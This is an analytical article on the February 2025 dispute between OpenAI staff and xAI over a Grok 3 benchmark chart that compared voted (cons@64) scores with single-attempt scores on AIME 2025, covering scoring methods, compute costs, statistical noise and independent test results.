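# The February 2025 dispute over xAI's Grok 3 benchmark chart

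## The exam, the two ways of scoring it, and xAI's chart

In February 2025 xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, launched the language model Grok 3 and presented a bar chart of scores on a mathematics exam. Two versions of Grok 3 had the tallest bars, above OpenAI's o3-mini-high model. The top Grok scores came from a majority vote over 64 answers to each problem, while the OpenAI score came from single attempts. On 20 February Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of cheating. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin answered that xAI had "just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY (2025) reproduced their posts from the social network X.

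### The exam

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is one stage in choosing the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites students through two qualifying contests, taking roughly the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and the top 5% on the AMC 12. The exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

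The AIME has two papers a year, AIME I on the main date and AIME II for students who cannot make it, and no student may sit both. In 2025 they fell on 6 and 12 February, as the MAA had announced in *2024-25 AIME Thresholds Are Available* (2025). AI developers give their models both papers, so "AIME 2025" in their charts normally means all 30 problems. Each problem is then worth 3.3 percentage points, and chance alone can produce a small gap between two models.

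The format is convenient for testing AI models because a program can grade the exam by comparing each answer with the correct number. It also gives full credit for a correct answer that a model reached by bad reasoning.

Companies wanted a new exam because the old ones had become unreliable. Language models learn from web text that includes past exams and their solutions, so a model may be recalling an answer it saw in training. Researchers call this contamination. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck et al., 2025) describes a site that avoids contamination by testing models on contest problems as soon as they are released, and it reports strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. The testing company Vals AI found that models did significantly better on the 2024 questions than on the 2025 ones and called the gap suspicious. That comparison is weaker evidence on its own, because an easier exam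 in 2024 would also produce a gap.

By 16 February, four days after the second exam paper, Zhang (2025) had released the problems as a downloadable dataset, *American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) 2025*. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, before either paper, so the model cannot have trained on the problems. Grok 3 came out after both papers, and xAI described it as still in training. On the MathArena leaderboard, Balunovic and colleagues put a warning sign beside any model released after the contest. The sign means that a model could have trained on the problems, and it is not evidence that xAI trained Grok 3 on them.

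The top 1% of human participants scored 84.4% on the 2025 exam, according to Balunovic and colleagues. In February 2025 the exam could still separate the best models from one another, but models have since come close to perfect scores. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 99.0%.

### Three scores from the same answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question, put twice, can produce two different answers. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME*, an analysis from the days after the first paper, has a small example. MathArena puts each question to each model four times, and on problem 5 o3-mini-high was right three times and wrong once. There are several ways to turn such a record into a score:

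- pass@1 is the share of problems a model gets right on a single attempt, usually averaged over several separate attempts. Problem 5 contributes three quarters of a mark.
- cons@64, short for "consensus at 64", takes 64 answers to each problem and marks only the most frequent one. People also call it majority vote.
- pass@64 counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 answers is right. xAI did not use it in the disputed chart, but it is easy to confuse with cons@64.

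Two invented problems show how far these scores can diverge. On problem A, a model answers correctly 40% of the time, and its wrong answers scatter over many numbers. On problem B, it answers correctly 30% of the time, but 50% of the time a particular mistake leads it to the same wrong number.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| cons@64 | about 100% | about 3% | about 50% |
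| pass@64 | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

Out of 64 answers to problem A, about 26 will be right. The other 38 or so are spread so thinly that no wrong number turns up more than a few times, so the right answer wins practically every vote. On problem B about 19 answers will be right, but about 32 will repeat the same mistake, so the right answer wins only about 3 votes in 100. Under pass@64 both problems count as solved, since the chance that all 64 answers to problem B are wrong is about one in eight billion.

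With enough attempts, voting gives the model full marks on a problem if the right answer is its most common answer, and no marks if some wrong answer is more common. The right answer doesn't need half the votes, so "majority" is a loose term. Voting raises the score of a model that is often inconsistent but rarely repeats the same wrong answer. It lowers the score on problems like B, where single attempts would average 30% and the vote gets almost nothing.

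Voting works well on AIME because there are a thousand possible answers, so random mistakes tend to produce different ones. But solvers sometimes make the same mistake. On problem 4 of the first 2025 paper, a solver who counts the pair (0,0) twice gets 118 instead of the correct 117. Lemmata points to a forum thread in which human contestants mourned the "118 gang". The AI models didn't make this mistake, but if a model made it consistently, voting would still give 118, however many attempts were counted.

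In voting, a program counts the answers automatically, without an answer key, so a user could do the same with a real unsolved problem. Pass@64 differs mainly in that it needs an answer key to find a correct answer among the 64. Voting also differs from "best of N" methods, in which a second program rates each answer and keeps the highest-rated one. Generating 64 answers takes about 64 times as much test-time compute as generating one. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer questions, as opposed to training.

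### What voting did for OpenAI's o1

OpenAI published both kinds of score side by side five months before the dispute, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The results covered o1 and an earlier version, o1-preview, on AIME 2024 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. All figures are percentages.

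| Test | o1-preview, pass@1 | o1-preview, cons@64 | o1, pass@1 | o1, cons@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Biology part | 65.9 | 73.7 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| Chemistry part | 59.9 | 60.2 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| Physics part | 89.4 | 89.5 | 92.8 | 94.2 |

On the mathematics exam, voting raised o1's score by 8.9 points and o1-preview's by 12.1. On GPQA it raised o1's score by only 0.7, probably because GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options. Wrong answers are split among only three options, so a common mistake can easily win the vote. On the biology part, voting lowered o1's score by 0.8 points, which is a fraction of one question, since the set has only 19 biology questions.

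The GPQA row also shows how the choice of score can change a ranking. On single attempts, o1 leads o1-preview by 4 points, but under voting o1-preview leads by 0.3. Comparing o1-preview's voted score of 78.3 with o1's single-attempt score of 77.3 would also make the earlier model look better.

OpenAI also had o1 produce 1,000 answers to each AIME 2024 problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function, which raised the score to 93%. The same model therefore scored 74%, 83% or 93% on the same exam, depending on how many answers it gave and how a program chose among them.

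### The chart

xAI presented Grok 3 in a livestream on X on Monday 17 February. It had two reasoning models to show, Grok 3 (Think) and the smaller Grok 3 mini (Think), which some of the launch material called "Grok 3 Reasoning Beta" and "Grok 3 mini Reasoning". xAI said that the reasoning model was a beta and still in training, and Musk told viewers to expect "some imperfections at first", according to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025).

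The rival that mattered most in the AIME 2025 chart was o3-mini-high. This is OpenAI's o3-mini at the highest of its three reasoning-effort settings, which control how long the model works on one answer. The news site Data Phoenix reported the figures for these three models:

| Model | pass@1 (solid part of the bar) | cons@64 (top of the shaded part) | Added by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3 | 93.3 | 16.0 |
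| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82 | 90.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini-high | about 86.5 | no score | none |

Reports give the o3-mini-high figure as 86.5 or 86.6. The chart also had bars for OpenAI's o1, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Tesla Oracle, *Elon Musk unveils Grok-3 and Grok-3 mini that outperform other AI chatbots*, 2025).

Grok 3 had the tallest bar, followed by Grok 3 mini and then o3-mini-high, but its lead came entirely from the shaded part of the bar. The three models' single-attempt scores were in the reverse order, with o3-mini-high 9 points ahead of Grok 3.

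The shaded part of Grok 3's bar represents nearly five of the 30 problems. Grok 3 got about 23 right on an average attempt (77.3%) and 28 right with the vote (93.3%). It gained those marks on problems where its answers varied between attempts but the right answer was the most common one. The smaller model's answers varied less, and it gained only about half as much from the vote. Its score of 90.8% comes to 27.2 problems, but a single vote on each problem would give a whole number, so xAI probably averaged several votes or split the credit for ties.

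In a post relayed by Data Phoenix, an OpenAI employee traced the o3-mini-high figure to MathArena and said it was the average of the model's results on the two exam papers. The figure is consistent with four attempts at each of the 30 problems, since 104 right answers out of 120 would give 86.7%. If that account is right, the chart combined xAI's tests of its own models with an outside group's pass@1 test of o3-mini-high.

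xAI drew similar charts for AIME 2024, GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench, and the reversal did not appear in those. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini-high on all three in its usual mode, without extra computation. It did not beat o3-mini-high in that mode on AIME 2025, the newest of the tests and the one least open to contamination.

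### What xAI disclosed, and when

The livestream left viewers with little idea of what the shading meant. Weights & Biases' *xAI Unveils Grok-3*, a summary dated 18 February, reported that the team had shown scores rising when the model could "think longer". It repeated the top AIME 2024 results, 93 for Grok 3 and 96 for the mini model, without mentioning a vote. The Batch attributed the high scores to a "large but unspecified" amount of computation.

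Tesla Oracle came closest to describing cons@64, reporting that Grok 3, according to its creators, solves the same problem many times before settling on a solution. A reader who already knew about cons@64 might recognise it in that description, but the report didn't mention that the number of attempts was 64 or that the o3-mini-high bar came from single attempts. Some of the press simply read off the tops of the bars. Beebom's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 3; Reasoning Model Beats o3-mini and DeepSeek R1*, for example, said that the Grok reasoning model did "much better" than its competitors on AIME 2025.

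More careful viewers noticed the shading but had to guess what it meant. One X user wrote on 18 February that if the light blue part stood for "best of N scores", then Grok 3 was really at about o1's level. The user had the wrong method but was right that the upper part of the bar came from repeated attempts. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, asked the same day what the shaded regions showed. Without that detail, Lambert wrote in *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, outsiders could not know how much computation each model had used to get its score. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Go Grok Yourself* that xAI had supplied only a handful of benchmarks, with no model card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests) and, at the time of writing, not even a blog post.

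xAI published its blog post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), on 19 February. *Grok 3 Beta* reported that Grok 3 (Think) had reached 93.3% on AIME 2025 "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". It also gave the pass@1 scores of both Grok models, from which Data Phoenix took the 77.3 and the 82. Readers who knew these terms could now work out what the shaded bars were.

A reader who did not know the term "cons@64" would have had more trouble, because xAI never explained it in the text of the post and used it only once, beside the 93.3%. The next sentence gives Grok 3's scores on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, 84.6% and 79.4%, without a label. xAI also wrote that the exam had come out "just 7 days ago", which was true of the second paper, but the first was 13 days old. xAI did not explain in the text how o3-mini-high had earned its score. Power's accusation followed the next day.

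## OpenAI staff's accusation and xAI's defence

Boris Power, who worked in applied research at OpenAI, posted the accusation on 20 February, three days after the livestream. Power was disappointed to see "the incentives for the grok team to cheat and deceive in evals" (the tests that developers run on their models). In the same post, which LatestLY printed in full, Power called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model" that xAI had no need to oversell. Power also made the much broader claim that o3-mini was "better in every eval".

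### OpenAI's case

The case against xAI rests on the company's own numbers. Grok led on AIME 2025 only because xAI scored its own models by a vote across repeated attempts and OpenAI's by single attempts. A vote would probably have helped o3-mini-high too, since it had raised the scores of o1 and o1-preview on the previous year's exam. o3-mini-high needed another 6.8 points, or about two more problems out of 30, to match Grok 3's 93.3%.

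OpenAI's model might have gained little from voting. It already solved 26 of the 30 problems, and voting doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. But OpenAI's results for o1 suggest that its model would probably have gained something, and a chart that uses voting only for xAI's model leaves that gain out.

Press accounts mention posts by other OpenAI staff without naming them. Data Phoenix relayed one that traced the o3-mini-high score to MathArena. LatestLY also reports that an OpenAI employee, possibly the same one, complained that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's score at cons@64.

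The word "deceive" is easier to defend than "cheat". The posts contain no evidence that xAI invented or altered a score, and the single-attempt scores on which Grok lost its lead came from xAI. The complaint is essentially that xAI put two different kinds of score side by side and let viewers rank them.

### "Better in every eval"

Checking Power's broader claim requires single-attempt scores on other tests. xAI's text gives few of these for Grok 3, but two later documents list them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, compares Grok 3 (Think) with several other reasoning models. A table that Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lists Grok's single-attempt scores separately from those based on voting across several attempts. Google took most of its rivals' scores from the companies' own reports, and the Qwen figures for Grok match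 Google's on the tests that both cover. These are therefore xAI's own results, and they don't show whether an outsider would have got the same scores.

The scores for o3-mini come from several sources. The chart descriptions in OpenAI's announcement of the model (2025) give o3-mini-high 83.6% on AIME 2024 and 77.0% on GPQA Diamond. Two other sources give higher figures. DeepBenchmark's *o3 mini*, on a site that collects benchmark results, lists 87.3% for AIME 2024, and *Grok 3 Scales Up* lists 80% for GPQA. For the programming test LiveCodeBench, *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points* (Buntz, 2025) gives 74.1%, taken from an earlier Google table. Buntz doesn't state the reasoning effort, but the Qwen team lists 66.3% at medium effort, so 74.1% is almost certainly the score at high effort.

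| Test | Grok 3 (Think) | o3-mini, medium effort | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.3 | 74.8 | about 86.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 83.6 or 87.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.2 | 76.8 | 77.0 or 80 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.6 | 66.3 | 74.1 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 76.0 | no score | no score |

Power was right about AIME 2025, where o3-mini-high led by 9 points, and probably about LiveCodeBench, where it led by 3.5. As on AIME 2025, the larger Grok model's announced LiveCodeBench score of 79.4% is above o3-mini-high's, but its single-attempt score is below. xAI didn't explain how it took a vote on computer programs, which can differ in every line and still do the same thing.

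The AIME 2024 scores are too close to show which model is better. Grok 3 leads by a tenth of a problem against OpenAI's 83.6% figure and trails by one problem against the 87.3% figure.

The claim fails on GPQA, where o3-mini was at best level with Grok 3. Grok 3 scored 3.2 points above OpenAI's own figure of 77.0% for o3-mini, a lead of about six of the 198 questions. Ethan Mollick cited the 77% at the time in a post about the launch, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Go Grok Yourself*. If the 80% figure for o3-mini is correct, the two models were level.

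o3-mini can't process images, so it has no MMMU score to compare with Grok 3's. xAI charted that test in its announcement, so "every eval" can't have meant every test xAI had reported. Grok 3 had also taken first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, though Lambert cautioned in Interconnects that the site tends to favour models that rarely refuse requests.

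How far Power's claim holds also depends on which models the post meant. Power wrote "o3-mini" without specifying a reasoning setting. At medium effort, which was ChatGPT's default, o3-mini scored below Grok 3 (Think) on all four tests that could be run on both models. If "grok 3" included the smaller Grok 3 mini, the claim is weaker still, because *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that, without extra computation, Grok 3 mini scored higher than o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench.

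Power's claim is easier to defend if it refers to Grok 3 with reasoning turned off. In that mode, xAI reported scores of 52.2% on AIME 2024, 75.4% on GPQA and 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, and o3-mini-high beat all three. But the disputed chart was about the reasoning models.

The same figures can be used to check the X user's claim that Grok 3 was at about o1's level, which would put xAI some nine months behind OpenAI. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* puts Grok 3 (Think) ahead of o1 by 9.6 points on AIME 2024, 6.7 on LiveCodeBench and 2.2 on GPQA, but behind it by 1.9 on AIME 2025. Without the vote, Grok 3 was somewhat better than o1 on three of the four tests. That was a respectable result for a company less than two years old, though the lead was smaller than the chart suggested.

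### xAI's case

Igor Babuschkin replied to Power the same day: "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". He attached a chart of AIME 2024 results, presumably the one from OpenAI's o3-mini announcement three weeks earlier.

The reply left out evidence in xAI's favour. The chart showed both scores for each Grok model, and the blog post named cons@64 the day before Power accused the company of deceiving people. A company trying to hide its single-attempt scores would have drawn just one solid bar up to 93.3%.

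OpenAI had also used repeated attempts for some of its most impressive results. When it previewed its o3 model in December 2024, it announced a rating of 2727 on the competitive programming site Codeforces. Lambert reported in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) that this score came from a consensus vote over an undisclosed number of answers. xAI, by contrast, disclosed how many answers it used for Grok 3.

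The preview also included results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a prize threshold of 85%. o3 scored 76% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87% with 1,024, so it passed the threshold only at the higher setting. Lambert thought the final answers were probably chosen by majority vote among the samples. In this case the prize organisers published the sample counts along with the scores.

A defender of xAI could also argue that the chart compared each model's best known results, and on 17 February the best known AIME 2025 result for o3-mini-high was its MathArena score. But nobody had tried to find the highest score o3-mini-high could achieve.

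### OpenAI's earlier charts

Whether xAI used "the same method" depends on what counts as the method. OpenAI introduced the shaded bars when it launched o1 in September 2024. A caption under the first results said that the solid bars showed pass@1 and the shaded region showed the score from a majority vote with 64 samples. The appendix gave both scores for every model in the comparison: o1, o1-preview and the older GPT-4o. Majority voting raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 from 9.3% to 13.4%.

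All three models in OpenAI's September chart were its own, and OpenAI's main claim about mathematics didn't depend on majority voting. o1 scored 74.4% in a single attempt, higher than either of the other two scored with majority voting. So the chart is a precedent for xAI's shading, but not for showing majority-vote scores for only one side of a comparison.

The o3-mini chart of January 2025 is a closer match, because it did mix the two kinds of score. It showed results on AIME 2024, since the 2025 exam hadn't taken place. OpenAI wrote that o3-mini at high effort outperformed o1-mini and o1, and that "the gray shaded regions" showed the 64-sample vote. According to the chart's text description, the older models' bars were grey and the newer ones' yellow. Together, these details place the shading on the older models' bars and not on o3-mini's. Data Phoenix also read the chart as comparing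 o3-mini-high's score on one attempt with o1's score on a vote.

In that chart the vote went to the model that OpenAI was trying to beat. In xAI's it went to the model that xAI was promoting. The table shows what difference this makes, using the o1 scores from September and the 83.6% from OpenAI's description:

| | OpenAI, January 2025 | xAI, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
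| Promoted model | o3-mini-high, 83.6 (single attempts) | Grok 3 (Think), 93.3 (vote) |
| Compared with | o1, 83.3 (vote) | o3-mini-high, about 86.5 (single attempts) |
| Lead with mixed scores | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Lead on single attempts | 9.2 | −9.2 |

OpenAI's mixed scores made its new model, o3-mini, look barely better than o1, though it was 9 points better on equal terms. If o3-mini-high's true score was 87.3%, its lead was 4 points with mixed scores and about 13 on single attempts, so the mixing still put the new model at a disadvantage. A reader who missed the meaning of the shading would have underrated o3-mini, but the same mistake with xAI's chart would have led them to rank the wrong model first. For this reason, Data Phoenix concluded that Babuschkin's defence was not entirely accurate.

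OpenAI's charts were not easy to read either. Two months before the dispute, Lambert called the meaning of the shading "a common missed detail" in OpenAI's posts about o1, and credited another X user with pointing it out. In an article in Interconnects, Lambert also complained that many of OpenAI's plots were misleading about how the models used extra computation. That article needed a correction because the version sent out by email had mistakenly used "pass@" for scores that came from majority voting.

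### What the two sides disagreed about

The numbers were hardly in dispute. One disagreement was over whether a comparison can mislead even when the company has labelled it. xAI's side argued that a reader who knows what the shading means can ignore it, compare the solid bars and see that o3-mini-high is ahead. OpenAI's side objected that people look for the tallest bar in a chart, and that xAI had designed this one so that its own bar was the tallest.

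OpenAI's staff had the stronger argument. xAI added the cons@64 label only in its blog post, after some of the press had ranked the models by the full height of their bars. Even readers who looked up cons@64 would not have learned from xAI's text that o3-mini-high's score did not use majority voting.

The other disagreement was over how far OpenAI's example excused xAI's chart. The example does weaken OpenAI's standing as an accuser, because the company had made shaded bars familiar, its readers had misunderstood them for months, and its staff objected in public only when a competitor used them. LatestLY, drawing on a TechCrunch report, noted that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though those showed its own models. Babuschkin's answer is also correct about the scoring, since both companies took a majority vote over 64 answers and drew the gain as a shaded extension.

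But OpenAI's example doesn't address Power's complaint, which was about the ranking. Even if OpenAI had done exactly the same thing, xAI's chart would still have given viewers the wrong idea of which model was better on one attempt. Lambert's remark about the shading is also awkward for xAI, because it was a public warning, made two months earlier, that readers did not understand this kind of chart.

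### The missing score

OpenAI staff complained that xAI left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score, but apparently there was no such score. OpenAI published its o3-mini charts before AIME 2025 took place, and they gave no voted score for the model even on AIME 2024. MathArena made only four attempts per problem, too few for a 64-answer vote. Neither Data Phoenix nor LatestLY cites a score in its account of the dispute, although one would have been OpenAI's best reply to Babuschkin.

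xAI therefore can't be accused of hiding a published result. It could have tried to produce one, because OpenAI had begun offering o3-mini to selected developers on 31 January with the high setting included. A vote would have taken 1,920 answers, 64 for each of the 30 problems. OpenAI could have run the same test more easily and published the result during the argument.

xAI could have compared the models fairly by ranking all three on their single-attempt scores, which were already on the chart, and presenting the vote separately as an extra result for Grok.

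Some people pointed to a different omission, OpenAI's o3. *Go Grok Yourself* quotes a user called Rex, who noticed that o3 was missing from the livestream chart and added its scores. They were clearly higher than Grok's, as Lambert also noted. xAI had a reasonable excuse for leaving o3 out, since the chart compared models that people could use, and OpenAI had announced o3 but not yet released it.

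### No correction

Neither company appears to have corrected anything. A July 2026 copy of xAI's announcement still gives the 93.3% score, with "cons@64" in brackets and no added note. The figure didn't need correcting, because nobody had shown it to be wrong, but a sentence explaining that o3-mini-high's score came from single attempts would have answered most of the complaint.

OpenAI's o3-mini announcement has no correction note either. Power claimed that o3-mini was better in every eval, which OpenAI's own GPQA figure contradicts. LatestLY's account, published three days after the exchange, doesn't mention Power retracting the claim.

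## What outside analysts added: computation, chance and independent tests

The two companies argued about how many attempts lay behind each score. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, other people objected that a comparison of scores is fair only if it also accounts for how much computation each model could use.

Teortaxes, a pseudonymous X user and an open admirer of the Chinese company DeepSeek, replotted the models' scores with majority voting included. Some readers saw the new plot as an attack on OpenAI and others as an attack on Grok. Teortaxes joked on 20 February that it was "DeepSeek propaganda", then added that Grok looked good in it and that OpenAI's "TTC chicanery" (TTC stands for test-time compute) deserved more scrutiny. The post, which LatestLY reproduced, put three pairs of quotation marks around the 1 in o3-mini-high's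 "pass@1" score, implying that even a single attempt at the high setting used substantial computation.

Lambert had already pointed out in Interconnects that xAI hadn't disclosed the computation used for the scores in its chart. Lambert also thought xAI had shown too few evaluations, with four in the livestream compared with 10 to 20 at the launches of DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini Thinking. Lambert thought Grok 3 very likely did not beat its rivals in every category, but saw a slim chance that xAI had skipped the other tests to save time. xAI's blog post, published the day after the livestream, showed slightly more, with charts of five tests for the reasoning models and a table of eight for the models with reasoning off. xAI launched Grok 3 without a model card, which might have recorded how much computation each score took.

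### One long attempt or several short ones

A reasoning model writes out its working in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A higher effort setting costs more because the model produces more tokens, and each one takes computation. Balunovic and colleagues recorded the length and cost of answers in their MathArena tests. The scores below are for AIME 2025, while the lengths and costs are averages over all the answer-only contests that each model took.

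| Model and effort | AIME 2025, pass@1 | Output tokens per answer | Cost of one run through a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 48.3 | 2,511 | $0.34 |
| o3-mini, medium | 76.7 | 6,892 | $0.92 |
| o3-mini, high | 86.7 | 14,526 | $1.92 |
| Grok 3 mini, low | 65.0 | 6,369 | $0.10 |
| Grok 3 mini, high | 81.7 | 21,917 | $0.34 |
| o1, medium | 81.7 | 13,324 | $24.06 |

One high-effort answer from o3-mini is about as long as two medium-effort answers or six low-effort ones. So even when a test gives two models the same number of attempts, one can use several times as much computation as the other.

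Raising reasoning effort from low to high also increased o3-mini's pass@1 score by 38 points and Grok 3 mini's by nearly 17. In xAI's chart, a 64-answer vote added only 8.8 points to Grok 3 mini's score on the same exam. Teortaxes was therefore right that "one attempt" can mean very different amounts of computation.

But "chicanery" is too strong a word. The high-effort setting was part of the model's name, and it explains only a small part of the imbalance in the chart. High effort roughly doubles the length of a medium-effort answer, while the vote uses 64 answers instead of one. At high effort, Grok 3 mini also generated one and a half times as many tokens as o3-mini-high.

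A larger model does more computation for each token, so counting tokens doesn't fully solve the problem. o1 got the same score as Grok 3 mini with fewer tokens, but cost about 70 times as much to run. Prices also include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to computation. Lambert called Grok 3 "certainly a very big model" and expected its cost to become clear only when xAI sold access through an API, which lets other people's programs use a model.

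The result of a "fair" comparison depends on what the tester holds equal. On one attempt each, o3-mini-high beats Grok 3 mini. At the prices xAI later charged, Grok 3 mini could make five attempts for the price of one by o3-mini-high, enough for a small vote on the answer. A run with 64 attempts would cost about $22, 11 times as much as o3-mini-high's single attempt. A user in a hurry might care more about speed than cost, and voting can still be fast because all 64 attempts can run at once.

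### The price of a matched test

Giving o3-mini-high the same vote as Grok would have taken 1,920 answers. The software developer Simon Willison recorded o3-mini's launch price as $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At MathArena's average answer length, the answers would have totaled 27.9 million tokens, and the whole test would have cost about $123.

That estimate may be a little high, since MathArena's average includes a harder contest. Vals AI's *AIME*, a leaderboard for the 2024 and 2025 exams, lists 11,650 tokens per question for o3-mini, which would bring the cost to just under $100. *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article in The Batch, reports that OpenAI also charged half price for large jobs that could wait.

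Either company could easily have afforded this, and so could many outsiders, although Willison noted that OpenAI at first limited the model to API customers who had spent at least $100. Outsiders could not have run the same test on Grok because its API was not yet available. xAI had promised access only "in the coming weeks".

MathArena's four attempts per problem give some idea of what the vote would have shown. Lemmata found that on the first paper, o3-mini-high missed problem 5 once, problem 13 twice, and problems 14 and 15 every time. It gave 16 wrong answers out of 120 across both papers, so those last two problems accounted for half of its errors.

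A vote would probably have fixed problem 5, where the error was a careless slip in a list of number sets, and perhaps problem 13. It could have fixed the last two only if the right answer, which appeared in none of four attempts, was the most common among 64. This is very unlikely for problem 15, because the model kept trying to prove the same false statement, and no model had ever solved that problem when Epoch AI published *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*. Epoch AI is a research group that tests models. xAI paid for this assessment of its next model, but Epoch kept editorial control.

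If the vote had failed on problems 14 and 15 and succeeded on everything else, o3-mini-high would have scored 28 out of 30, or 93.3%, the same as Grok 3. This rough estimate, based on very few attempts, suggests that a matched vote could have erased Grok 3's lead but would probably not have put OpenAI's model clearly ahead.

### How much of the gap could be chance

Thirty problems make a small sample. If the exam is treated as a random draw from all the problems its organisers might have set, the standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on one exam and its average over many such exams. For a score *p* on *n* problems, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For o3-mini-high, this gives √(0.865 × 0.135 / 30), or 6.2 percentage points. Averaging several attempts at each problem reduces the error somewhat, so 6.2 is an upper estimate.

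If the two models had sat separate exams, the standard error of the gap between them would be larger still, because both scores would vary:

| Comparison on AIME 2025 | Gap in points | Gap in problems | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (vote) ahead of o3-mini-high (single attempts) | 6.8 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| o3-mini-high ahead of Grok 3, both on single attempts | 9.2 | 2.8 | 9.9 |
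| o3-mini-high ahead of Grok 3 mini, both on single attempts | 4.5 | 1.4 | 9.4 |

Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and none of these reaches even one.

The calculation overstates the uncertainty because both models were tested on the same problems. A hard exam lowers both scores, so the gap between them depends only on the problems that just one model solved. If Grok 3 with voting solved 28 problems, and o3-mini-high solved 26 of those 28 and no others, the standard error of the gap falls from 7.7 points to 4.6.

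A difference of two problems is still weak evidence. If the models were equally good, each of those problems would be like a coin toss, and both would go to the same model half the time. Even a perfect score wouldn't have been conclusive, since four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. o3-mini-high had already solved all but four problems, scoring 26, so too few were left for one vote per problem to show that another model was better.

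Balunovic and colleagues give o3-mini-high's score as 86.7% ± 6.1. The 6.1 is close to the standard error above, but it is the margin of a 95% interval, which is normally about two standard errors on each side. The interval is this narrow because they count 120 answers, while the calculation above counts 30 problems. Their method treats four attempts at one problem like attempts at four different problems. Four failures on problem 15 are not four independent pieces of evidence about a model's ability, so the interval is probably too narrow as a guide to other exams.

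Only the variation between runs matters for the narrower question of which model did better on this exam, and that variation seems to be small. Balunovic and colleagues took 100 answers per problem from each of four other models and calculated 25 separate four-attempt scores for each model. Each model's scores were close together. The order of the solid bars in xAI's chart is therefore probably right for AIME 2025, but it is much weaker evidence of which model is better at mathematics in general.

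Grok 3 mini's voted scores do not correspond to whole numbers of problems in either year. Its 95.8% on AIME 2024 corresponds to 28.75 problems out of 30, and its 90.8% on AIME 2025 to 27.25. Since both are multiples of a quarter, xAI may have held four votes on each problem and averaged the results. It is less likely that xAI split the mark between tied answers, because a quarter of a mark would require a four-way tie. Both explanations are inferred from the scores, as the text of xAI's post mentions neither averaging nor partial credit.

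### What independent testers found

MathArena tests each model with the settings its developer recommends. Balunovic and colleagues mention that xAI cited their results in its Grok 3 announcement, which supports the OpenAI employee's account of where the o3-mini-high score came from.

Outside analysts later tested Grok 3 mini at high effort and got 81.7%, almost exactly the 82% that xAI had reported for single attempts. This match is good evidence that xAI measured the smaller model honestly. The analysts also ran both small models on a harder contest, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and their order reversed.

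Vals AI and Epoch AI also compared the same two models. Vals AI ran each model eight times on the 2024 and 2025 exams and averaged the single-attempt scores. Epoch AI used 45 problems from unofficial practice exams written by students at a training programme called OTIS. These exams imitate the AIME and have the same kind of whole-number answers, according to Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*. In its Grok 4 assessment, Epoch rated them somewhat harder than the AIME.

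| Test | Problems | o3-mini | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (Balunovic and colleagues) | 30 | 86.7 | 81.7 |
| HMMT 2025 (Balunovic and colleagues) | 30 | 67.5 | 74.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (Vals AI) | 60 | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| OTIS practice exams (Epoch AI) | 45 | 77 | 78 |

Balunovic and colleagues ran both Grok 3 mini and o3-mini at high effort. Epoch AI did too, according to its *Grok-3 mini* and *o3-mini (high)*. Vals AI doesn't state the setting it used for o3-mini, but the length of the model's answers suggests high effort. Vals AI lists Grok 3 mini twice, and the table gives the better result. The other entry, with answers about a third as long, scored 70.6%.

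The two models were about equally good at this kind of mathematics. Each led on two of the four tests, and the gaps on the last two were less than one problem. o3-mini-high's lead on AIME 2025 was real, but it didn't carry over to similar contests.

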